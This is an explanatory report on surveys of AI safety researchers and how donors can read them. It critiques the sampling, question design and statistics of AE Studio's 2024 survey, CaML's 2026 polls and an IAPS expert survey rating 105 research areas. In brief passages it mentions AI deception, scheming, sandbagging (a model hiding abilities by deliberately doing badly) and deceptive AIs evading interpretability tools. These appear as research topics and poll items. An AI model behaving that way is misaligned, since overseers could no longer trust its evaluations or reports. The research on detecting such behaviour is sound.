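# Surveys of AI safety researchers on the most promising research and organisations

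## What the surveys ask and what a donor needs to know

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, and philanthropy pays for a good part of it. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became the main grantmaker for work on extreme AI risks and had given the field $330 million by 2023. A donor can choose among dozens of organisations and about as many research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work based on a particular idea of how to make AI safer, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or dangerous-capability evaluations (testing what harm a model could help someone do).

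Since 2020, think tanks, companies and individual bloggers have surveyed safety researchers about which research and organisations are most promising. Most of these surveys are small, with 50 to 125 respondents, and they differ considerably in whom the organisers approached and what they asked. Some donors use them for lack of anything better, because nobody can directly measure what donors most want to know.

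### The quantity a donor wants

The marginal usefulness of a grant of G dollars to a project is (R₀ − R₁) / G, where R₀ is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the donor keeps the money and R₁ is the probability if the project gets it. This is the reduction in risk per dollar granted. More loosely, marginal usefulness is the good that one more dollar or researcher does in a project, as opposed to the worth of the project's whole field.

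No charity can observe both what happens with a donation and what would have happened without it, and this problem is worse in AI safety. Campos and Schiff point out that an extinction event is by definition unique, so there are no past cases from which to learn what works, and if no catastrophe comes, it is still hard to say which project, if any, prevented it. They contrast this with environmental work, where a funder can at least track water quality, wildlife diversity or carbon dioxide emissions. Funders of AI safety rely on indirect indicators, and which ones they choose depends on what they already believe about how AI will develop.

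A donor also needs to know what would have happened without the grant. In Campos and Schiff's example, Alice receives a grant for a line of research that ten other teams are also pursuing. Even if her results are excellent, the grant may have achieved little, because another team might have found the same thing without her. Sometimes people disagree about whether a grant did good or harm. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. Critics say the grant sped up a company whose progress raises the risk from AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety.

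*'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, a post named after the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a direct attempt, taking about 20 hours, to estimate how cost-effective marginal donations to AI safety nonprofits would be. The writer narrowed the options to six organisations that were seeking donations but could not confidently rank them, and suggested that the crowdfunding platform Manifund invite experts to comment on the projects it lists.

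*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) estimates how much difference a grant makes, though only for a stand-in outcome. An employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch ran its AI forecaster on 18 open funding proposals. The tool estimated the probability that a named outside actor would make costly use of each project's work by the end of 2028, first with no grant from the donor and then at two levels of funding. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had the highest probability without a grant, 78%, and full funding raised it by only 3 points. The campaign group ControlAI gained most, going from 39% to 70%, for $1 million. AI Safety Camp gained more per dollar than either, with 10 points for $50,000, which is more than six times ControlAI's rate. The project most likely to succeed can therefore differ from the one a grant helps most, and from the one it helps most per dollar.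 But these figures are an automated tool's guesses, published by the company that sells it, and the outcomes are not equally valuable, so they don't show which grant is best.

### Why the top-rated field may not be the best place for the next dollar

The same point applies to whole fields, as an invented example shows. Field A has 500 researchers, spends $100 million a year, and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Field B has 10 researchers, spends $2 million a year, and lowers it by 0.2 points. Every respondent asked which field is more promising would truthfully pick A, because it does ten times as much good.

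A donor now has $1 million, enough to fund five more researchers in either field. In A they mostly work on problems that other teams would have solved a few months later, and the risk falls by another 0.002 points. In B they take on a project that nobody had time to start, and the risk falls by 0.04 points. The donation therefore does twenty times as much good in B, the field that came second. The respondents answered correctly, but the question was about the fields, and the donor needed to know what another $1 million would achieve in each.

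A small field can be a worse bet than a large one. B may have only ten researchers because the good ideas ran out, in which case five more would add nothing.

Effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources, have a standard way of breaking such judgements up. Importance is how much harm the world would avoid if researchers solved a problem and others used the solution. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets at present. With suitable units the three multiply into the quantity the donor is after:

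good per dollar = (good per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness. A million dollars increases field B's resources by 50 per cent and field A's by one per cent.

Real agendas differ in size about as much as the invented ones. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting a model's behaviour through further training, and 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, as in the example above, $10 million pays for 25 people for two years. They would increase the unlearning workforce by at least 50% and the iterative alignment workforce by less than 5%.

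Some surveys use a single question to cover both tractability and neglectedness. In *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether an additional $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements" in a research area. The sum is fixed and comes on top of existing funding, so a crowded area should score lower. That works only if respondents know roughly how much money the area already has and keep it in mind while they answer.

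### What respondents rate

The most common survey question is how promising a field is. In 2024, the company AE Studio asked alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) to rate research directions from very unpromising to very promising. It reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Respondents to such a question might rate the whole field, its best work or the next project in it, and the organiser can't tell which.

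Other organisers ask about threats. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked researchers to divide probability among five routes to an existential catastrophe and an "other" category. One of the organisers confirmed, in a discussion of the survey under the same title, that it was not meant to capture views on interventions. A donor needs those views too, because the most likely threat may be one that money does little to reduce, or one on which governments and companies already spend heavily.

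A question about where resources should go comes closer to what a donor needs to know. In *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, which at least made them think about money. But "more funding" doesn't specify how much, or whether the money would come from another goal's budget or from new donors, and one person could reasonably give different answers in those two cases.

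Asking for exchange rates makes respondents state their trade-offs. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in the field to value various goods, including $1 million for a good grantmaker, in units of one extra safety researcher. These comparisons resemble the ones a donor has to make, but his unit was a typical graduate of a training programme ("at the center, not the margin"), not the one it would admit with slightly more money.

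Finally, organisers can ask what people think of a named organisation. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* proposes Manifund features that include one-click verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team". Ratings of research areas cannot express that judgement, which is a serious gap because donors give to teams. Even a high opinion of a team does not show whether it could use more money or whether another funder is about to provide it.

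### Who answers

The population of a survey is everyone whose views the organiser wants to describe. The sampling frame is the list of people the organiser could ask. There is no official register of AI safety researchers, so every organiser has to draw up a frame, and the choice of whom to list does much to shape the results. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett listed 135 researchers at leading safety and governance organisations, with some independent researchers. O'Brien and colleagues started from people who had written key publications in each of their research areas, which favours people who publish and areas that already have a literature.

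The response rate, the share of people invited who answered, was 56% in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett and about 10% in the one by O'Brien and colleagues. A low rate is worrying if those who answered think differently from those who didn't, because the results then misrepresent the whole group invited (nonresponse bias).

AE Studio and Alexander did not use a list and invited anyone who saw the call. This produces a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered, with no known chance of selection. AE Studio promised a $40 donation for each eligible participant, which probably increased participation. Nobody can calculate a response rate for such a survey because nobody knows how many people read the post without responding.

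A donor should keep surveys of AI experts in general separate from surveys of safety researchers, because they sample different populations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15%. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth responded. Many respondents to such surveys have never worked on safety. The surveys are therefore useful for learning whether concern about AI risk extends beyond people who work on it professionally, but much less useful for choosing between two safety agendas.

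A Likert scale is a short set of ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Organisers usually convert the answers to numbers. AE Studio used −2 to +2, and O'Brien and colleagues used 1 to 5. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is also based on agreement with statements, in this case about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level across a wide range of tasks) should do. O'Brien and colleagues cite it as a model for their method.

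| Survey | When | Organiser or sponsor | Invited | Answered | What respondents rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | The researchers themselves | 135 | 75 | Probability of five risk scenarios and "other" |
| Rethink Priorities | October–November 2022 | Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy | 229 | 107 | Funding for 53 goals in AI governance |
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* | Published 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 92 | 51 | Agreement with 50 statements on what AI companies should do |
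| AE Studio | 2024 | AE Studio | Open call | About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists | Promise of research directions and of charitable causes |
| *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* | About 2024 | Scott Alexander | Open call | 61, of whom he kept 50 | Value of various goods in units of one extra researcher |
| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024–March 2025 | IAPS | 515 | 53 | Importance and tractability of 105 research areas |

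Organisers of invitation-only meetings also polled field leaders in 2023 and early 2026 about what the field lacks and where more effort should go.

### From a researcher's belief to a donor's decision

A researcher might believe that another million dollars would do far more good in unlearning than in interpretability. Her belief has to pass through five steps before it can affect a grant, and it can be lost at any of them.

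To be counted, a researcher first has to be on the organiser's list or happen to see the call, and then find the time to answer. If most of the people who share her view are too busy, the survey will miss it.

A survey question may also fail to cover what a respondent believes. If the organiser asks which catastrophe is most likely, even a careful answer won't show what she thinks about unlearning.

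A respondent may think money would do ten times as much good in one area as in another, but if she strongly agrees with the survey's statement about each, she gives both a 5 and the scale hides the difference.

The organiser combines the respondents' answers, usually by taking a mean. If respondents rated only the areas they knew, as in the IAPS survey, the means for two areas come from different groups of people, and part of the gap between the means may be due to one group rating more generously than the other.

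Donors have to interpret the results themselves. A survey of research areas might find that respondents rank unlearning above interpretability. To decide which team to fund and how much to give, a donor also has to judge whether the team does the work well and whether someone else would have funded it. Respondents to such a survey give no opinion on either question.

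## Surveys open to anyone who saw the call

The easiest way to survey a field is to post a link where researchers will probably see it. Newcomers and independent researchers whom a mailing list might miss can then take part, but the respondents are self-selected. AE Studio recruited this way for two surveys in April 2024, and a research group did much the same for a series of polls in the summer of 2026.

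### Who answered in 2024

AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment research programme, ran one survey for technical alignment researchers and another for effective altruists who work on other causes. It recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists completed the roughly 15-minute surveys. They answered questions about their background, filled in standard psychological scales for personality, moral values and willingness to take risks, and then gave their views on the field.

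Alignment researchers qualified for the $40 donation if they had grant funding at the time, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports $3,720 in donations from the alignment survey, which is $40 each for 93 people. So about a quarter of the 125 respondents either did not qualify or did not choose a charity. The company generally kept everyone in the results and reports that stricter criteria made no statistical difference to the main findings.

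Most of the alignment respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. About 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Twenty-two people (18%) said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

One reader who had started the survey and given up commented on the results, saying that it was long and had compulsory questions that didn't interest them. They also thought that a little-known company new to the field would put many people off. The commenter therefore expected the respondents to be mostly junior people who were less involved and valued their time less, and expected the "leaders" among them to run small and sometimes informal organisations. The commenter warned that this was speculation from a hazy memory.

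The organisers replied with a list of about two dozen employers and programmes that respondents had named, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. They added that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. They also pointed out that $40 for a quarter of an hour of a respondent's time works out to $160 an hour.

The commenter abandoned the survey for reasons a busy researcher might well share, but one case can't show how many others did the same. The reply is convincing that the sample does not consist mainly of hobbyists, if four in five respondents have funding. It is weaker evidence of seniority, because short grants count as funding as much as permanent posts do, and some 60% of the sample had been in the field for less than two years. An employer is listed if even one respondent names it, however junior that person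 is. The $160 donation is also weak evidence of seniority, since a flat sum is worth least to the people whose time is worth most.

The organisers' figures all describe the people who answered. Without a sampling frame, they have no matching figures for the whole field, so they cannot tell whether respondents resemble it. Suppose a field has 100 senior and 400 junior researchers, and 80% of the seniors but only 30% of the juniors favour theoretical work, or 40% overall. If 5 seniors and 120 juniors answer an open call, the figure among respondents is 32%. An organiser working from a list of the field would see that only 5 of the 100 seniors had replied and could contact the rest, but an organiser using an open call would not know how many seniors there were. A bigger sample would not help if the extra replies came in the same proportions.

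Another commenter asked AE Studio how many alignment researchers there were in total and what share of them the survey had reached. The question is important, but an open call gives the organiser no way to answer it.

### What the researchers rated highest

The company added up the points, from −2 to +2, that respondents gave each research direction. The directions came out in this order:

1. Evaluations and interpretability, which both study existing models.
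2. Methods for controlling a model's behaviour, such as eliminating deception, further training, editing the model directly and making its goals robust.
3. "Make the AI solve it", which means having AI systems do the alignment work. The best-known example at the time was OpenAI's superalignment project.
4. Theory, including designs that are provably safe and corrigibility (making an AI that accepts correction from people).

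The categories came from an earlier review in the same series as Arb Research's, and a different grouping could have changed the order.

Adding up points can hide disagreement. If half the respondents find theory very promising and half find it very unpromising, theory scores zero, just as it would if nobody had an opinion. A donor would want to tell these cases apart, because if respondents are split, half the field is badly mistaken and it may be worth finding out which half. AE Studio published the anonymised answers, so anyone can look at the spread. The scale also lets respondents call every direction very promising, whereas a donor with a fixed budget can give more to theory only by giving less to other directions, such as interpretability.

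MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, reported in the comments that its summer 2024 applicants and prospective mentors had similar priorities, with understanding existing models first and theory last. This makes it less likely that the order was a quirk of one sample. Because the MATS group included mentors, it is also slight evidence that the order isn't only a beginners' view, though MATS gave no separate figures for mentors. But people who apply to MATS and people who answer surveys on LessWrong probably read many of the same things, so the two groups are far from independent.

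The mix of respondents can still affect the scores. According to a later comment on the same page, among 719 MATS applicants who stated their gender, mechanistic interpretability was the research interest that leaned most towards men. About 72% of MATS applicants in summer 2024 were men (2.6 for every woman), compared with 84% in the survey. Interpretability might have scored somewhat lower in a sample with more women, though it might still have come first.

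An open call would also reach different people today. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts the rise in MATS applications at roughly twentyfold over three years, so many of today's safety researchers probably had no part in the 2024 answers. Practice has changed too. In *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger thezvi wrote in autumn 2026 that handing alignment work to current AI systems now seems to be the plan, and that this is close to the worst plan possible. If he is right that this is the plan, AI companies are now counting on the direction that came third in 2024. A donor would then need to ask what a grant could add to work that those companies have every reason to fund themselves.

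### Predicting what colleagues think

AE Studio asked many of its questions twice, first for respondents' own views and later for what they thought the community believed. For the research directions, the predictions came very close to the actual ratings. The company called the predictions "impressively accurate" and concluded that researchers' general models of the field are well-calibrated.

That conclusion goes too far. A forecaster is well-calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. The survey instead compared predictions with colleagues' opinions, and the two would match just as well if those opinions were wrong. For example, if 100 researchers all came to prefer direction A after reading the same influential essay, and each knew the others had read it, they would predict each other's preference perfectly even if the essay was mistaken.

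A very good match might even be a small reason for caution. If everyone knows the accepted view, some respondents may simply repeat it, and 125 answers would then contain less information than 125 independent judgements. AE Studio reports that some respondents worried in their written answers that the community is small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. It had a language model summarise these answers and doesn't say how many people made the point.

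The same researchers predicted their colleagues' views badly on other questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought that their colleagues did. They expected colleagues to see progress in AI capabilities and work on alignment as incompatible, but most disagreed. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before artificial general intelligence arrives.

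The effective altruists made the largest of these mistakes about AI risk. They predicted that their community would rate it and existential risk in general as the most promising causes, with a mean of 4.43 on a five-point scale, but the actual mean was 3.84, below global health and animal welfare. One commenter suspected that the most involved people would be keener on AI safety. The company compared respondents by their years in the movement and found no significant difference at any cut-off, though it acknowledged that this is an imperfect measure of involvement.

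AE Studio also noticed that these predictions resembled the actual distribution of funding more than the respondents' own ratings did. It attributes this to people mistaking the priorities of large funders such as Open Philanthropy for those of the community. Donors who ask an insider what people in the field think may therefore hear what other donors have already decided, so it is better to ask for the insider's own opinion.

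### The sponsor's reading

The alignment researchers generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. The directions they rated highest were therefore the best of a set they found inadequate.

Some researchers have since become more hopeful. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. These are the views of two individuals, and the article's own position is that alignment isn't solved.

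The company is openly interested in what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, most of which it would put in the theory group, which came last. In 2024 Berg and colleagues took the doubts about progress and coverage as further reason to pursue these approaches. They suspected that evaluations and interpretability had come first because researchers can make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress there in the short term. They considered these directions a local optimum, better than similar alternatives but not the best overall strategy.

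The doubts about coverage support part of this. If researchers think plausible approaches are missing, somebody should look for them. But the doubts don't favour any particular neglected approach, and some are neglected because the people who examined them were unimpressed. A field that is not on track might just as well need more money for its existing work, or more time. Over 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which would provide that time. Respondents said how promising they found each direction but were not asked why, so the company's explanation about prestige is a guess.

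AE Studio could probably also have read any result as support for its own programme. It took the low score for theory as a sign that theory is neglected, and it could have taken a high score as an endorsement. To its credit, it states its interest plainly and warns readers not to conclude that everyone should leave theory for interpretability. It also released its analysis code and the survey answers, so a sceptical donor can redo the analysis.

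### Forum polls and a panel in 2026

In June 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the EA Forum how far they agreed with seven statements. The three organisers wanted to know where opinion was divided and to use the answers in planning the work of their group, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML). They had an interest of their own, since CaML generates artificial text for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, so that future AIs will take the welfare of animals and digital minds into account (CaML, *Compassion in Machine Learning*).

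One statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the stage the group works on. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, objected that he expected no current approach to succeed. Brazilek replied that this counted as disagreeing, as did believing that later training is sufficient. "Disagree" votes could therefore come both from people who think today's methods are hopeless and from people who think they are nearly good enough, and the average would not show the difference.

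A second round, funded by BlueDot Impact, followed on 30 July. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) promised to compare the forum's answers with those of a named panel of researchers. CaML has now published that comparison as *What is the alignment community thinking*. Fourteen panellists first answered 14 statements in private, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Forum readers then cast 1,444 votes on the same statements and one more, or about 96 per statement.

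Two of the statements came with a note that they were about where to spend the next dollar, not which area matters more overall. That is much closer to a donor's question than asking what is promising. One of these statements was that, at the margin, work on s-risks from AI (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on x-risks (existential risks such as human extinction). The forum leaned against it (−1.2) and the panel leaned in favour (+1.2), the largest gap between the two groups on any statement.

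The panel's answers can't show that the experts see something the public has missed. Its answers to this statement had a standard deviation of 3.2, the highest in the survey. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of researchers, the uncertainty range around their mean would be about −0.6 to +3.0, so researchers as a whole might well lean the other way. The panel was also far from random. Howie Lempel commented that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and that at least two others were focused on suffering. He doubted that anyone would describe close to half of core alignment researchers that way. CaML called the criticism fair, and it describes most of the panel as focused on s-risk in the EA Forum version of its article. The LessWrong version lacks that description, although CaML does mention the panel's likely bias among the caveats at the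 end.

The panel and the forum also overlap. At least four panellists had commented on the June polls, and one of them, Dickens, commented on the July polls too. Another panellist, Cameron Berg, is the first author of the 2024 alignment write-up. The two groups saw slightly different questions, because the organisers added clarifications after hearing from the panel.

Both groups disagreed that research on s-risks is making good progress and is on track. The forum's mean was −2.0, and only 3 of 73 voters agreed, none of them strongly. The alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 also doubted that their field was on track, but many of the respondents here may never have worked on s-risks.

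The polls also covered interpretability, which shared first place in 2024. On the forum, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was nearly neutral, at +0.4, and some panellists said the answer would depend on how the AI was trained. These results don't contradict the 2024 ranking, because a tool that a deceptive AI can evade may still be useful on other models, and nobody asked whether interpretability deserved more money.

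Ambiguous wording made the answers harder to interpret. Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter, wrote that his answers could run from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions, and that he would give the results very little weight. Jonah Woodward, one of the organisers, replied that more precise questions might be less accessible. Another voter changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment that the question meant something else. Votes split into two camps on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML suspects that some people judged neglect against the moral stakes and others against what most people think. It also could not distinguish voters who had no idea from those who had thought hard and ended up in the middle.

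The statement closest to the organisers' mission drew the most agreement. Among forum voters, 89% agreed that compassion should be one of the characteristics that alignment promotes, alongside others such as honesty and harmlessness. CaML takes this as broad support for the values it wants to instil. But voters did not have to give anything up for compassion, so someone could agree with the statement and still think that additional funding should go to almost anything else.

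## Experts rating 105 research areas

AE Studio and CaML asked about a few broad directions and statements. For IAPS, O'Brien and colleagues divided technical safety research into 105 narrow areas and asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of each. Surveys rarely cover both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts judged how severe various risks are and who is responsible for them, but not how well anyone could reduce them. Because only 53 people answered the IAPS survey, most of its 105 areas got very few ratings.

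### How the survey worked

The organisers based their list mainly on a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models. They revised it after talking to about 15 experts, then tested it on a small group. They left out governance and prioritised work on AI models themselves or their immediate surroundings, such as the hardware they run on. They sorted the 105 areas into 20 categories, including robustness, privacy and multi-agent interactions.

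In December 2024 the survey team invited 470 researchers, most of whom had written key papers. Because some categories drew few answers, in February 2025 the team invited another 45 people who worked on those. Of the 53 respondents, 43 described their background. Of those 43, about half were academics, and 84% gave machine learning or computer science as their main field.

Respondents picked one or more categories that they knew about and rated the areas in each, which took about ten minutes per category. They could skip an area or answer "I don't know". Otherwise they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

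- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable advances on those problems.

The organisers multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get its promise score. The highest possible score is 25, and an area with a mean of 4 ("agree") on both questions scores 16. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

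### What came top and bottom

Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow ranked first. Several of the highest-ranked areas involve testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Mathematical theory about why neural networks learn ranked last.

| Rank | Research area | Promise score | Mean importance | Mean tractability | Number of ratings (importance, tractability) |
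|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 21.25 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | CBRN evaluations | 20.22 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9, 9 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4, 4 |
| 6 | Detecting latent capabilities | 18.59 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16, 16 |
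| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8, 7 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 13.06 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4, 4 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 10.86 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7, 6 |
| 74 | Theory of why oversized networks still learn well (double descent) | 6.67 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3, 3 |
| 75 | Theory of how training algorithms favour some solutions (implicit bias) | 6.22 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3, 3 |
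| 76 | Theory of how training searches for good solutions (loss landscapes) | 4.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3, 3 |

As in AE Studio's survey, theory did badly. All six areas under "theoretical foundations and provable safety" ranked 45th or lower.

The 29 missing areas include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as the safety of systems other than language models, such as robots. Evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research are also missing, although the other three areas in that category came second, third and fifth. Too few people rated the missing areas to give them scores, so a donor should treat their promise as unknown rather than low.

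Donors also have reason to check the recommendations against the ranking. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues advise anyone with less than $10 million to fund dangerous-capability evaluations, work on systems of several interacting AI agents, and "scalable oversight tools". They say these areas have strong expert consensus, though for CBRN evaluations that consensus is among only three people. Scalable oversight usually means ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check, but the five areas in the survey's category for it ranked 32nd, 43rd, 47th, 63rd and 69th. O'Brien and colleagues may have meant the monitoring of AI agents, which ranked fourth.

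### Errors in the paper

According to the paper, the 15 most promising areas all had means of at least 4 on both questions, but the areas ranked 11th and 12th had tractability means of 3.86 and 3.5. Under that rule, the areas ranked 16th and 19th would replace them. One is about how AI agents share information with each other, and the other is about aligning AI with several value systems at once. The area ranked 12th, understanding how language models reason, is also on the paper's list of important areas where progress is hard, so a reader could take it as either a good or a bad use of $10 million.

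The paper gives a response rate of 10.6%, but 53 respondents out of 515 is 10.3%. It also reports 546 assessments and a mean of 5.2, apparently per respondent. But 53 people averaging 5.2 assessments each would have made only about 276. The 5.2 is probably the mean per area, since 546 divided by 105 areas is 5.2, and the average respondent rated about ten areas.

These mistakes don't affect the promise scores, though the first changes which areas belong on the shortlist. O'Brien and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025, and its submission history shows no corrected version.

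### What three or four ratings can show

The first-place area's score is based on three importance ratings, all of them 5, and four tractability ratings with a mean of 4.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, its mean importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise score from 21.25 to about 19.1, which would have tied it for fourth place with cyber evaluations. A rating of 1 would have put it in a three-way tie for 14th.

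A confidence interval gives an idea of how far a small sample's mean may be from the mean of all the experts who could have answered. For four ratings, the usual 95% interval is

mean ± 3.18 × s / √4

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings differ, and 3.18 is the multiplier that statisticians use for a sample of four. If s is 1, the margin is about 1.6 points. A mean of 4.25 would then be compatible with a true mean anywhere from about 2.7 to the top of the scale. The formula also assumes that respondents are a random sample of experts, which these were not.

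A standard deviation of 1 is realistic for this kind of question. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts to rate, also on a scale from 1 to 5, how important 68 projects were for making AI systems secure. The average standard deviation was 0.89.

The formula doesn't work when all three ratings are identical, because s is then zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. Identical ratings can occur by chance. If only 37% of experts would give an area a 5, three experts chosen at random would all do so about one time in 20. In this survey, 29 of the 76 ranked areas had only three or four importance ratings, so one or two such coincidences would not be surprising.

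Areas with few ratings also tend to end up at the extremes of a ranking, because one or two unusual raters can move the mean a long way. The eight areas with three importance ratings ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th, 68th, 70th, 74th, 75th and 76th, while the five areas with 14 or more all ranked between 6th and 25th. Some of this difference may be real, since the mathematical theory at the bottom probably has less to do with preventing severe harm.

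Research funders have the same problem when they score grant applications. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated how many reviewers a funder needs for a given precision. With a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, four reviewers can only distinguish scores a whole point apart, and a precision of 0.1 takes 384 reviewers. They also had students score proposals for short films, and the order of five closely matched proposals changed as more students scored them. One started near the bottom and settled in first place only after 25 people had scored it.

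The IAPS ranking also has many close scores. The areas in 10th and 20th place are only two points apart on the promise score, or about a quarter of a point per question, so the order within that range means very little.

Detecting latent capabilities, which came sixth, has much better support than the area in first place. It covers finding harmful abilities that tests have missed, including those a model hides by deliberately doing badly. Sixteen people rated it, and they largely agreed. The 95% intervals for importance and tractability both start just above 4, so experts as a group probably agree with both statements, if these 16 are fairly typical. If a donor wanted to act on a single high score from this survey, this would be the best choice.

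### Experts rating their own field

Specialists know more about their field than outsiders do, but they often chose it because they thought it was important, and they benefit if donors agree. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the survey was anonymous. They suggest that future organisers ask respondents what they work on and use the answers in the analysis.

Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. The paper presents this as a strong signal to funders, but it doesn't show much optimism, because the average respondent rated about ten areas. If each area had only a one-in-three chance of getting two such high ratings, about 98% of people who rated ten areas would still have given them to at least one, which is almost exactly the share in the survey.

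Respondents gave some areas low ratings even within the categories they chose. Those who rated the theory of deep learning gave its four areas mean importance ratings between 2 and 2.7. The category that includes the top-ranked area also includes the 70th-ranked area, the limits of transformers (the design behind current language models).

Comparing categories is a bigger problem, because different people rated different categories. All six areas of multi-agent interactions ranked in the top 18, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that this is a critical field. But the same small group probably gave nearly all of those ratings, with at most seven people rating any one area. If these people rated generously, all six areas would have ranked higher, so the six high ranks are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

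Some very similar areas appear in different categories, so comparing their scores gives a rough check on whether the groups of raters had similar standards. "Cyber evaluations" scored 19.1, and "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities", in the cybersecurity category, scored 18.1. Two areas that involve keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) inside protected hardware scored 14.6 and 15.7. These close scores suggest that the groups' standards were fairly similar, although some people may have rated both categories.

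Gekker and colleagues avoided the problem by giving all their workshop participants the same list of projects. The drawback is that some people then rate work they know little about.

### What the promise score leaves out

Multiplying the means treats the ratings as quantities, but a 4 for "agree" isn't twice as much as a 2 for "disagree". The ratings also measure how sure people are, not how large a benefit they expect. Suppose one area would certainly reduce the risk of severe harm by 10%, while another has a 50% chance of halving it and otherwise does nothing. A careful respondent might strongly agree that the first would significantly reduce the risk and be neutral about the second, even though the second would reduce it by 25% on average, two and a half times as much.

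The definition of severe harm covers everything from an accident that kills 101 people to human extinction. An area that would prevent many such accidents but not extinction could get a 5 for importance. Donors who care mostly about extinction can't tell from the scores which kind of harm the respondents had in mind.

Gekker and colleagues tried to make high ratings count for more. They converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions their raters had seen. This can reverse the order of two projects. If ten people all give one project a 4, while another gets five 5s and five 2s, the first has the higher average on the original scale (4 against 3.5), but the second has the higher average on the converted scale (50 against 10). They acknowledge that this method may exaggerate extreme ratings.

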